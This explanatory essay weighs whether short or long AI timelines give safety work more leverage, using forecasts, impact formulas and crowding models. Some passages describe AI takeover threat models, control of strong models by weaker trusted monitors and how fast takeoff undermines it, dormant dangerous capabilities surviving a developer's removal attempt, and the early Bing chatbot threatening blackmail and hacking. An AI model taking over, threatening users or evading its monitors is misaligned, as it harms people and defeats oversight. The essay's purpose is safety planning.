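# Do short or long AI timelines offer more leverage for safety work, and how does it depend on who builds transformative AI?

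## The question and the terms it needs

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will take for artificial intelligence to transform civilisation. Timelines matter greatly in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, because some safety work produces results within months and some only after a decade or more. Most public debate is about when the technology will arrive. Far less research has examined how much good a given effort would do if the technology arrived early or late. Someone who thinks a late arrival is more likely may still do better to prepare for an early one, if the same effort would achieve much more in that case.

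Suppose a safety researcher is deciding, at the end of 2026, how to spend the next several years. The researcher could improve techniques that already work on today's models, such as using a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one, or help build a community of safety researchers in China, so that Chinese developers have local experts to turn to in 2040. If AI systems can do all the work of AI research by the end of 2027, the Chinese community will be about a year old, and the company that builds them will very probably be American, with models that the existing techniques fit. If this happens in 2040 instead, a Chinese company may well be in front, and techniques that suit the transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, may be obsolete, since that design dates only from 2017.

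The researcher therefore has to weigh several factors that depend on when transformative AI arrives: how much risk there is to remove, how many other people will be working on it, which work can wait, how much influence safety-minded people have over whoever builds the technology, and how good the future would be if the world avoided disaster. Several of these also depend on where the technology is built, and the later it arrives, the less safe it is to assume that one of today's American companies will build it.

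### The terms

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers the term transformative AI to alternatives such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence. He means AI capable enough to change civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord compares this vague threshold to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for without knowing exactly where it begins. He uses this threshold because most plans need to pay off before the world crosses it. The upheaval would probably disrupt any that came to fruition later.

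A timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which transformative AI might arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff could last months if AI systems that do AI research build better systems that do the research even faster, a loop called an intelligence explosion. It could last years if each improvement has to wait for new chips and factories. A small head start matters more in a faster takeoff, and at the extreme a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

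The builder is whichever organisation first develops transformative AI, whether a company, a government project or a company under state direction. The safety community is the small group of researchers, policy staff, funders and company employees who work mainly to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the phrase "AI safety" has become associated almost entirely with a circle of nonprofits that chiefly fear existential risk, and outsiders still dispute many of the circle's premises.

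### Three reference cases

The main attempt to put numbers on the researcher's dilemma is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill of Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define three cases by when AI systems can do all of AI research and development without human researchers. "Short timelines" means by the end of 2027, "medium timelines" by about 2035, and "long timelines" by about 2045.

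In the 2027 case, the world looks much as it does now. Governments and most industries make limited use of AI, no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists, and takeoff is probably fast because it comes mainly from better software. By 2035, AI at or above the current level has had most of a decade to spread through the economy, with good and bad effects, and today's leading companies may no longer be ahead. By 2045, the safety community has had close to twenty more years to think and save money, takeoff is probably slower, and China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead.

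Automating AI research is not itself transformative AI in Ord's sense. The cases assume that it leads to transformative AI, quickly if takeoff is fast and later if it is slow. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Taylor and MacAskill wrote, and it is now about a year away. Work aimed at the short case has to produce results during 2027, which rules out nearly anything that begins with recruiting and training people.

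### What forecasters expect

Four sets of forecasts from 2026 span most of informed opinion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised them in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, after Ord's essay was published. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has longer timelines. The most distant dates come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction), reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

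| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
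| Erdil, in conversation with Patel | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Experts: median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047. Both assume it happens before 2100 |

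The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to master only one profession, and no company has to sell it. The panel's milestone covers every desk job and limits the price, and the panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. Wording alone can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the report, much disagreement remains even when people share a definition and look at the same data.

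The panel's median of 2050 is also conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers only 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the median falls between those years.

But the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when AI was already progressing faster than it forecast. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that one model could already do so for tasks of 3.1 hours.

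METR also supplied the evidence behind the AI Futures Project's new dates. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts had put the chance of AI contributing that much by November below 4%. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR grants that much of the redacted material can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

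Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to project when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line, with no further speed-up, gave July or September 2027. Extending workers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, keeping only simulated runs that matched METR's figure, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on figures from a single company and would all be wrong if those figures were.

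Others read the same report more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below even, but he would be surprised if nobody slowed down and nothing close existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones found that most of the safety community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

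Erdil's dispute with Kokotajlo is mainly about takeoff, specifically whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep improving themselves through many rounds before the gains run out. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than half. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also separates takeoff from timelines. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the November evidence as a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to run away once it arrives. The distinction matters for planning because people would still have time to act after an early milestone if takeoff were slow, but not if it were fast.

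### What a single date leaves out

A forecast that Kokotajlo made earlier in 2026, which Ord reproduces, shows how little a single year conveys. It concerned AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On this forecast, someone who prepared only for the most likely term had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

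Two people can share a median forecast and still need different plans. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, dates that nearly match the three reference cases. Suppose a second forecaster has the same median but is sure that the date lies between 2032 and 2036. If a Chinese research community needs ten years to mature, until 2036, the second forecaster should expect it to be ready too late. On Alexander's numbers, it has about a 45% chance of being ready in time, if the probability between 2034 and 2045 is spread evenly. Techniques for the models of 2026 would be useful if AI arrives by 2027, which Alexander gives a 25% chance and the second forecaster rules out.

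Forecasters also revise their medians. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters over time and shows Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Anyone who rebuilt a career around each new median would have changed course twice in two years, and a research community could not work that way. Governments and companies can also shift the date, since the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 holds only if nobody deliberately slows development. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as defence staffs treat contingencies, preparing for any plausible and grave outcome without first agreeing on its probability. Ord argues for spreading the community's work across the whole range of possible dates.

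### Where the question comes from

On 5 November 2020, Kokotajlo asked on the online forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* Transformative AI looked closer than before, and Kokotajlo wanted to know whether anything besides probability should lead people to plan for short or long timelines. One example was neglect. If little time remained, fewer people would be working on safety, so one more would count for more. The meaning of "short" has changed since then. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, as Ord recalls from an essay by Helen Toner, it could mean ten to twenty years, which would now count as medium or long. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney distinguishes which timelines are likelier from those in which people can have more impact, and observes that likelihood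 has drawn far more attention. Taylor and MacAskill call the impact side "leverage" and set likelihood aside. They also consider the value of the future that safety work would save, which earlier discussion had mostly left out. They roughly estimate that this value is 30–50% higher on medium timelines than on short ones and lower again on long ones, chiefly because China would by then have more influence over the future.

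## What leverage means, and whether riskier worlds offer more of it

Leverage is the good that a piece of work would do, on average, if a particular timeline turned out to be the real one, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The researcher choosing between better monitoring techniques and a Chinese safety community therefore has six quantities to estimate, one for each project in each of the three reference cases, before considering how likely each case is. People who call short timelines "higher-leverage" have some kind of work in mind, since leverage depends on the work as well as the timeline, and one kind of work can be valuable in a timeline where another is wasted.

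Once a researcher has estimated a project's leverage on each timeline T, the project's expected good is the sum, over all timelines, of P(T) × leverage on T, where P(T) is the forecast probability of T. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, a project that helps only if transformative AI arrives in 2027 has to do more than twice as much good in that case to beat one that helps only if it arrives in 2035.

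Leverage is different from high stakes and from urgency. If an AI takeover were certain whatever anyone did, everything would be at stake, but work against it would have no leverage. A close deadline makes all work feel pressing, but work is urgent only when it has to happen now or not at all, and urgent work may still achieve little. Recruiting students for the Chinese community, for example, may be urgent for its effects in 2036 and still achieve almost nothing by the end of 2027.

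### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill divide the long-run good that safety work can do into two parts. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI systems take control from humans. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future that follows if they never do, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. In words:

- Takeover impact = probability of the timeline × risk removed × value of the future without a takeover
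- Trajectory impact = probability of the timeline × chance of no takeover × improvement in that future

Dropping the probability of the timeline from each line leaves the leverage.

For the same thing in symbols, let Q₀ be the chance of no takeover if a person does nothing and Q₁ the chance if the person does the work. Let V₀ and V₁ be the value of the future without a takeover in the same two cases, on a scale where 0 is the value of the future after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. Then, with all four quantities estimated for timeline T:

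- Takeover impact = P(T) × (Q₁ − Q₀) × V₀
- Trajectory impact = P(T) × Q₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

The newsletter version of the same research note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives this sum in a footnote, with different letters and without P(T). Since a takeover counts as zero, the expected value of the future is Q × V, and the work changes it from Q₀V₀ to Q₁V₁. Adding and subtracting Q₁V₀ splits this change into the two terms. Trajectory impact uses Q₁ because a better future also adds value in the cases where the work itself prevented takeover, though the gap between Q₀ and Q₁ is tiny for one person's contribution.

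The split comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, which gives an example where the two parts have opposite signs. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction through bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also make every later century 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. Let the value of the future without this government be 1. Removing the risk is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the change in trajectory is worth 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore does more harm than good, even though it eliminates that risk.

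MacAskill and Assadi count any existential catastrophe in Q, including a permanent global dictatorship, while Taylor and MacAskill count only AI takeover. In Taylor and MacAskill's version, a human dictatorship therefore appears as a low V, and work against AI-assisted coups counts as trajectory impact. Their version also assumes that nobody can improve the future after a takeover, so it would need a third term to cover attempts to influence what an AI system does with the world after taking over.

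The formulas also show how the two kinds of work compare. Suppose the chance of no takeover (Q) is 80% and the value of a future without a takeover (V) is 0.2, close to Taylor's figure for short timelines. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Raising V from 0.20 to 0.21 is worth 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, four times as much. This ratio is Q/V, so it changes with the timeline whenever the risk or the value does.

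### Why an early arrival is probably riskier

The usual argument that short timelines offer more leverage starts from the belief that takeover is more likely on them. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to estimate how much more likely, and asked which arrival date for superintelligence would minimize total existential risk. McAleese borrows a distinction from Nick Bostrom. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of nuclear war does. A step risk comes all at once with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence. Delay gives people more time to make the step safe but keeps them longer in the vulnerable condition.

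McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between Ord's estimate of 10% for the whole century, assuming people make a serious effort, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible if nobody had worked on the problem. McAleese supposed that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Returns might diminish as researchers used up the easy problems, but more people were joining the field, and experiments would become more relevant as researchers learned which techniques the first superintelligence would use. McAleese assumed that these effects would combine into a roughly linear decline, which gives a risk of 45% for superintelligence created in 2027, 37% in 2035 and 27% in 2045.

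McAleese compared that one percentage point a year with the state risks. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change together add about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less, so on those numbers alone waiting is much safer. The comparison is closer once other dangerous inventions are included. Using Ord's figures, McAleese put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% over the century, nearly as much as the 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence that came before those inventions could help people survive them, so waiting helps only until the next dangerous technology is due. Taylor and MacAskill recognise the same drawback, but they include it in V, as a reason why the future is worth a little less on long timelines.

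Both of McAleese's main inputs are guesses, needed only to the nearest factor of ten, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Taylor and MacAskill give three reasons for the same direction. A later arrival leaves more years to put money and people into preventing a takeover. It also leaves eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields that might help, such as cybersecurity and mathematics, perhaps assisted by AI at today's level. Finally, takeoff is likely to be slower if AI arrives later.

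Their last reason depends on how people hope to prevent a takeover. The most workable methods use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones. The weaker models provide training signals, monitor the stronger models' behaviour, secure important computer systems against attack and help with alignment research. If each generation of models is only a little better than the last, the trusted model is close enough in capability to its successor to be useful. If capabilities jump within weeks, the trusted model falls too far behind, and human decision-makers have less time to notice and react.

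Short timelines and fast takeoff probably go together. One reason is the order in which AI is likely to automate the loops that could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that improves software, one that improves chip technology and one that expands chip production. The software loop is the quickest, and AI will probably automate it first. The production loop is the slowest and will probably come last. An early intelligence explosion would therefore tend to run on software alone and be faster than a later one, which would depend more on factories.

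The second reason is that if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to make, AI both arrives late and improves slowly once it has arrived. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives rough estimates of this effect. It defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's median assumption was that training the more capable AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. On that assumption, takeoff had about a 25% chance of taking less than a year and about a 50% chance of taking less than three years. If training took only 10³¹ operations, those chances rose to about 40% and 70%.

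Some constraints on AI progress are also more likely to matter if capable AI is hard to build and takes a long time to arrive. Developers have sped AI up partly by giving a growing share of the world's chips to training, and that share can only grow so far. Chip designs may also approach the limits of current technology.

The link is loose, though. In Davidson's figures, an enormous change in difficulty shifts the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by only 15 percentage points, and Davidson called the probabilities "not robust". Evidence for an early arrival is also weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, as Davidson's reaction to METR's report in November 2026 illustrates. Some late arrivals could also be abrupt. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which cheap, powerful chips pile up before anyone knows how to use them for superintelligence. Many organisations could then afford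 to build it, including some too small to pay for a safety team. So if a timeline is long because a crucial idea is missing, it could end abruptly once somebody finds that idea.

Caution could have a similar effect. In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Garfinkel imagines a disaster in 2035. Companies have been holding back their systems, so when a firm tests one with the public, it is much more advanced than anything people have dealt with before. The firm believes it has removed the system's dangerous abilities, but they are only dormant. Although eight more years have passed, the world still encounters the new system all at once.

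Taylor and MacAskill's strongest counterargument is that today's methods might be unusually safe. Developers train current systems on a vast amount of human writing before training them towards particular goals, so the systems already have a deep grasp of human values. Teaching such a system to act on those values should be fairly easy. It would be much harder with a system that had learned from scratch to win a strategy game such as StarCraft and had never needed to understand what people care about. If transformative AI arrives by 2027, it will almost certainly come from today's methods, but by 2045 less safe methods may have replaced them.

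Human writing also contains plenty of bad behaviour to copy. Garfinkel lists imitation as one source of misalignment, alongside badly chosen feedback in later training and chance, and quotes Microsoft's early Bing chatbot threatening to blackmail and hack a user. The counterargument also weakens if developers come to rely less on human text and more on trial and error. Taylor and MacAskill give it some weight, but not enough to change their conclusion that the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. They don't estimate how much lower.

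### The S-shaped curve

How much risk one person can remove depends on how much risk there is and on how close the world is to the point where a little more work would change the outcome. A riskier world has more risk to remove, which suggests that work there does more good, but it may be further from that point.

A simple model makes this exact. Suppose humanity avoids a takeover if the quality of its safety effort, E, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, which nobody knows in advance. If a person's beliefs about the difficulty follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the logistic, with its middle at D, then the chance of success is

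Q = 1 / (1 + e^(D − E))

with effort and difficulty measured in units of the distribution's spread. Plotted against effort, Q traces an S. It is nearly flat when success is very unlikely, steep in the middle and nearly flat again when success is almost assured. The slope, which is the gain in Q from a little more effort, is Q(1 − Q). Another way to put it is that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever on the curve it falls.

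| Risk of takeover (1 − Q) | Slope, Q(1 − Q) | Gain from the same work, relative to a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

The same work therefore removes about 2.8 times as much risk when the risk is 50% as when it is 10%, and about five times as much as when it is 95%. Leverage rises with risk until the risk reaches 50%, then falls.

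AI safety writers know this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI takeover, particularly his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, an investor asks a computer security expert to advise a drone company whose head does not take security seriously. The expert puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Even after that fivefold improvement, the chance of success rounds to 0.0%. The expert would be interested in a project that started with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise to about 47%.

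The curve explains why people give opposite advice about which worlds safety work should focus on. People who think takeover is unlikely often reason that most of the danger lies in a few unusually bad worlds, those with short timelines and fast takeoff, and that safety work should concentrate there. People who think takeover is very likely often reason that the worst worlds are already lost, so safety work should focus on the worlds it can still save, which probably have longer timelines.

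Both conclusions follow from the slope, Q(1 − Q), which is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. Among worlds where failure is unlikely, Q is close to 1 and the slope is almost equal to the chance of failure, so work does the most good in the riskier worlds. Among worlds where success is unlikely, the slope is almost equal to the chance of success, so work does the most good in those with a better chance of success.

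Suppose an optimist puts the risk of takeover at 30% on short timelines and 5% on longer ones. The slopes are 0.21 and 0.0475, so short timelines offer more than four times the leverage. A pessimist who puts the risks at 99% and 80% gets slopes of 0.0099 and 0.16, so longer timelines offer about 16 times the leverage. Both think short timelines are riskier, but the optimist should prioritize work that pays off on short timelines and the pessimist work that pays off on longer ones.

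Garfinkel gives a version of the advice without the mathematics. In "bumper" scenarios the world will be fine whatever anyone does, and in "waterfall" scenarios it is doomed whatever anyone does, so neither deserves much worry. People who work on catastrophic risk should mostly assume that they are in a "tightrope" scenario, where protection is hard but possible. Which scenario is real depends on how strong the protections need to be. It is a bumper scenario if weak constraints on developers are enough, and a waterfall scenario if only extreme ones would be.

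Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the actual world on the steep part of the curve. He argues in *Success without dignity* that events could go many different ways and that every improvement helps the odds. But the essay does not distinguish short timelines from long ones, and the average world may be in the middle of the curve while worlds with short timelines are much lower down. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, describes worlds with short timelines, a sudden takeoff and no easy route to alignment as "pretty doomed". It recommends spreading bets across possible worlds, with a good share on those where alignment is easy.

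For someone whose risk estimates are near the middle, the difference in risk between timelines hardly matters. On McAleese's straight line, the risks of 45% for 2027, 37% for 2035 and 27% for 2045 give slopes of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore remove only about 6% more risk than the same work aimed at 2035, and about 26% more than work aimed at 2045. McAleese's figures support the claim that short timelines are riskier, but the extra risk they show is a poor reason to concentrate on short timelines. It is a strong reason only for someone who thinks longer timelines are fairly safe, with a risk of 10% or less, and short ones are dangerous but not hopeless.

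A single risk estimate is also not enough to determine the slope. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50%. One thinks the problem is moderately difficult and the outcome could go either way. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, or nearly impossible, with a 1% chance. For the second person, the slope is 0.0099 in either case, about a twenty-fifth of the first person's. Evidence about which of these views is right matters as much as the risk estimate itself.

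The comparison also assumes that uncertainty about the difficulty is equally wide on every timeline. It is probably wider on long ones, because people know less about the systems, builders and governments of 2045 than about those of 2027. Doubling the spread halves the curve's slope at every level of risk, which favours short timelines by more than McAleese's difference in risk does. The curve also treats a year of one person's work as the same amount in every world, although it may be a much smaller share of the total when many other people are working on the problem. Models of when funders should spend use the same curve.

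### Whether the value of a world matters

In 2023, some people who compared short and long timelines argued that how good or bad the future looks on a given timeline should affect plans only through people's ability to change it. If AI arrives next year and nobody can alter what follows, it makes no practical difference whether that future is wonderful or terrible.

In Taylor and MacAskill's formula, work that changes neither Q nor V has no leverage, however large V is, because both terms are zero. A good world can also offer very little leverage. Suppose one world has a 99% chance of no takeover and a future worth 0.5 without one, for an expected value of about 0.5. A worse world has a 50% chance and a future worth 0.2, for an expected value of 0.1. On the S-shaped curve, a small amount of effort against takeover adds 0.0099 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 per unit in the good world and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05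 in the bad one. The work therefore does about ten times as much good in the bad world, although that world's expected value is only a fifth as high.

But V still multiplies the risk that the work removes. If a person can lower the risk by one percentage point on either of two timelines, and the future without a takeover is worth 0.2 on one and 0.3 on the other, the work does 50% more good on the second. So the 2023 argument is wrong if "ability to change" a world means ability to change the probability of takeover. If it means ability to change the world's expected value, the argument is right, but that ability already includes V, so anyone applying the argument has to estimate V first. Taylor and MacAskill regard adding the value of success as the most important point of their note, ahead of any of their numbers.

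The difference in how much success is worth is large enough to change which timelines offer more leverage. Taylor and MacAskill roughly estimate that success is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, so work against takeover has to remove 30–50% more risk on short timelines to be equally good. If the S-shaped curve alone had to make up that difference, and the risk on short timelines were 50%, the risk on medium timelines would have to be below about 26% on the lower estimate, or about 21% on the higher. McAleese's risk figures are much closer together than that, and with them medium timelines offer roughly 20–40% more leverage, before accounting for how many other people are working on the problem. That ordering depends entirely on the estimate of how much success is worth, and Taylor and MacAskill admit that on a different day they might have rated the future highest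 on short timelines.

For trajectory work, extra takeover risk always lowers leverage. A better future has value only if humans keep control long enough to have it, so the value of an improvement is proportional to Q. The same improvement is worth 1.8 times as much at a 10% takeover risk as at 50% (0.9 / 0.5). Unlike the leverage of work against takeover, the leverage of trajectory work doesn't peak at intermediate risk. This is why Taylor and MacAskill tentatively direct people who do trajectory work towards 2045, although they are unsure whether improvements would be easier to make by then. If the risk on short timelines were 95%, an improvement to the future after 2027 would matter only one time in twenty.

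## How crowded safety work is in short and in long timelines

To apply the S-shaped curve to one person, a planner has to know how much safety work everyone else will have done by the time AI arrives. Kokotajlo raised this question of crowding in 2020, and it is still the basis of one of the main arguments for concentrating on short timelines. An hour of work does more good if AI arrives soon, because people will have done less safety work by then and each additional hour adds less as the total grows.

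### More time means more work

The premise that more safety work gets done in total if AI arrives late is hard to dispute. Suppose a fixed group of 1,000 people thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2045. Even if they all spend the whole of 2027 preparing for the early arrival, they do 1,000 person-years of work on it. If AI doesn't arrive then, they have eighteen more years to prepare for the late arrival, which adds up to 18,000 person-years.

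The field's growth widens the gap in crowding between short and long timelines. Forethought's Taylor and MacAskill estimate that effective altruism, the movement from which much of the safety community came, has grown 10–25% a year. At that rate, a field would be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and 5.6 to 55 times as large at the end of 2045. If the field has always grown at a steady rate, the total work ever done grows by the same factors.

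Governments and other philanthropists would add to this, because they would have longer to notice the risk of takeover and spend money on reducing it. A slow takeoff might also let safety organisations use AI systems as researchers, as many as they could pay for and all equally skilled. A human researcher's hour would then be a very small part of the total research effort.

### Why another hour adds less

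How much less depends on how effort turns into safety. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten, a natural assumption is that every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose preventing a takeover needs somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years of work, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. If people have done R person-years by the deadline, the chance that they have done enough is

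Q = ln(R / 1,000) / ln(1,000)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more person-year adds about 1 / (6.9 × R). The value of another year, or another hour, is therefore proportional to one over the total effort. The table assumes a total of 10,000 person-years by the end of 2027 and growth of 10–25% a year after that.

| Deadline (end of year) | Total person-years | Chance of success | Gain from one more person-year |
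|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10,000 | 33% | 14.5 in a million |
| 2035 | 21,000–60,000 | 44–59% | 6.8–2.4 in a million |
| 2045 | 56,000–555,000 | 58–91% | 2.6–0.3 in a million |

Measuring effort on a logarithmic scale has a similar effect on the S-shaped curve, where the gain from one more year becomes proportional to Q(1 − Q) / R. Without the division by R, medium timelines had 20–40% more leverage than short ones, based on McAleese's risk figures and Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of the value of success. Dividing by R reverses the order, so that work against takeover has about 1.5 to 5 times as much leverage on short timelines as on medium ones.

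Returns don't always diminish, though. Suppose someone is 78% confident that the problem needs between 50,000 and 200,000 person-years. A total of 10,000 is then almost certainly too little, and adding to it achieves almost nothing. On the S-shaped curve for that belief, an extra year of work does about 24 times as much good when the total is 60,000 as when it is 10,000. People who think short timelines are nearly hopeless, and who are fairly sure how much work is needed, can consistently reject the crowding argument.

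### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the argument into formulas. The paper compares "AI soon", meaning roughly human-level general AI within twenty years, with "AI later", meaning in the fifty years after that. The dividing line is 2035, so the short and medium reference cases both count as "soon". The paper leaves out arrival times beyond seventy years because current work would probably matter less if AI took that long.

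Both models assume that people have very little idea how difficult either problem is, so returns are logarithmic. The models differ in how work done today affects the work other people do later.

In the direct-work model, it has no effect. The value of an extra unit of work on AI soon (S), relative to one on AI later (L), is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and r is the total resources people will have devoted to it by the deadline, with less relevant work counting for less. The factor n is how useful work done now is compared with work done when AI is nearly here. Cotton-Barratt calls n nearsightedness, because people can see better what will help with a near problem than with a distant one.

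In the growth model, work attracts more work. Effort on each problem grows exponentially, so someone who raises the total to date by 1% also raises it by 1% at every later date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more effort adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total is. The deadline therefore drops out, and what matters is h, the work already done on each problem:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

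Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at the institute.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total resources by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

Using the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at AI arriving soon is about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at AI arriving later, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two.

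The inputs are very uncertain. Combining the lowest estimates in the direct-work model gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153, although the extreme estimates may not all have come from the same person. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the result, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change it substantially.

The report concludes that neither work on AI soon nor work on AI later is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one often beats a typical one in the other. It argues that work on AI later is useful mainly because it attracts more people and attention, and that organisers should design it to do that. It adds that the community may be investing too little in work on AI soon, because only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while later generations can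 also work on a late one.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that fear of embarrassment discouraged people from preparing for early AI. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, the work will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases, and few people will spend twenty years on a project that will probably look foolish. A large and confident effort aimed at early AI could also damage the field's reputation if AI came late, though Cotton-Barratt thought people could guard against this.

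Some of the inputs have changed since 2015. For example, Scott Alexander's median of 2034 makes the probability ratio about 1 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-work model gives 15 and the growth model 3. But much of today's research studies existing language models, so more work may now have been done on early AI than on late AI. If so, the last ratio is below 1 and the growth model favours later AI again. The models therefore now differ less over probabilities than over whether a given piece of work brings in other people.

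### The size of the field in 2026

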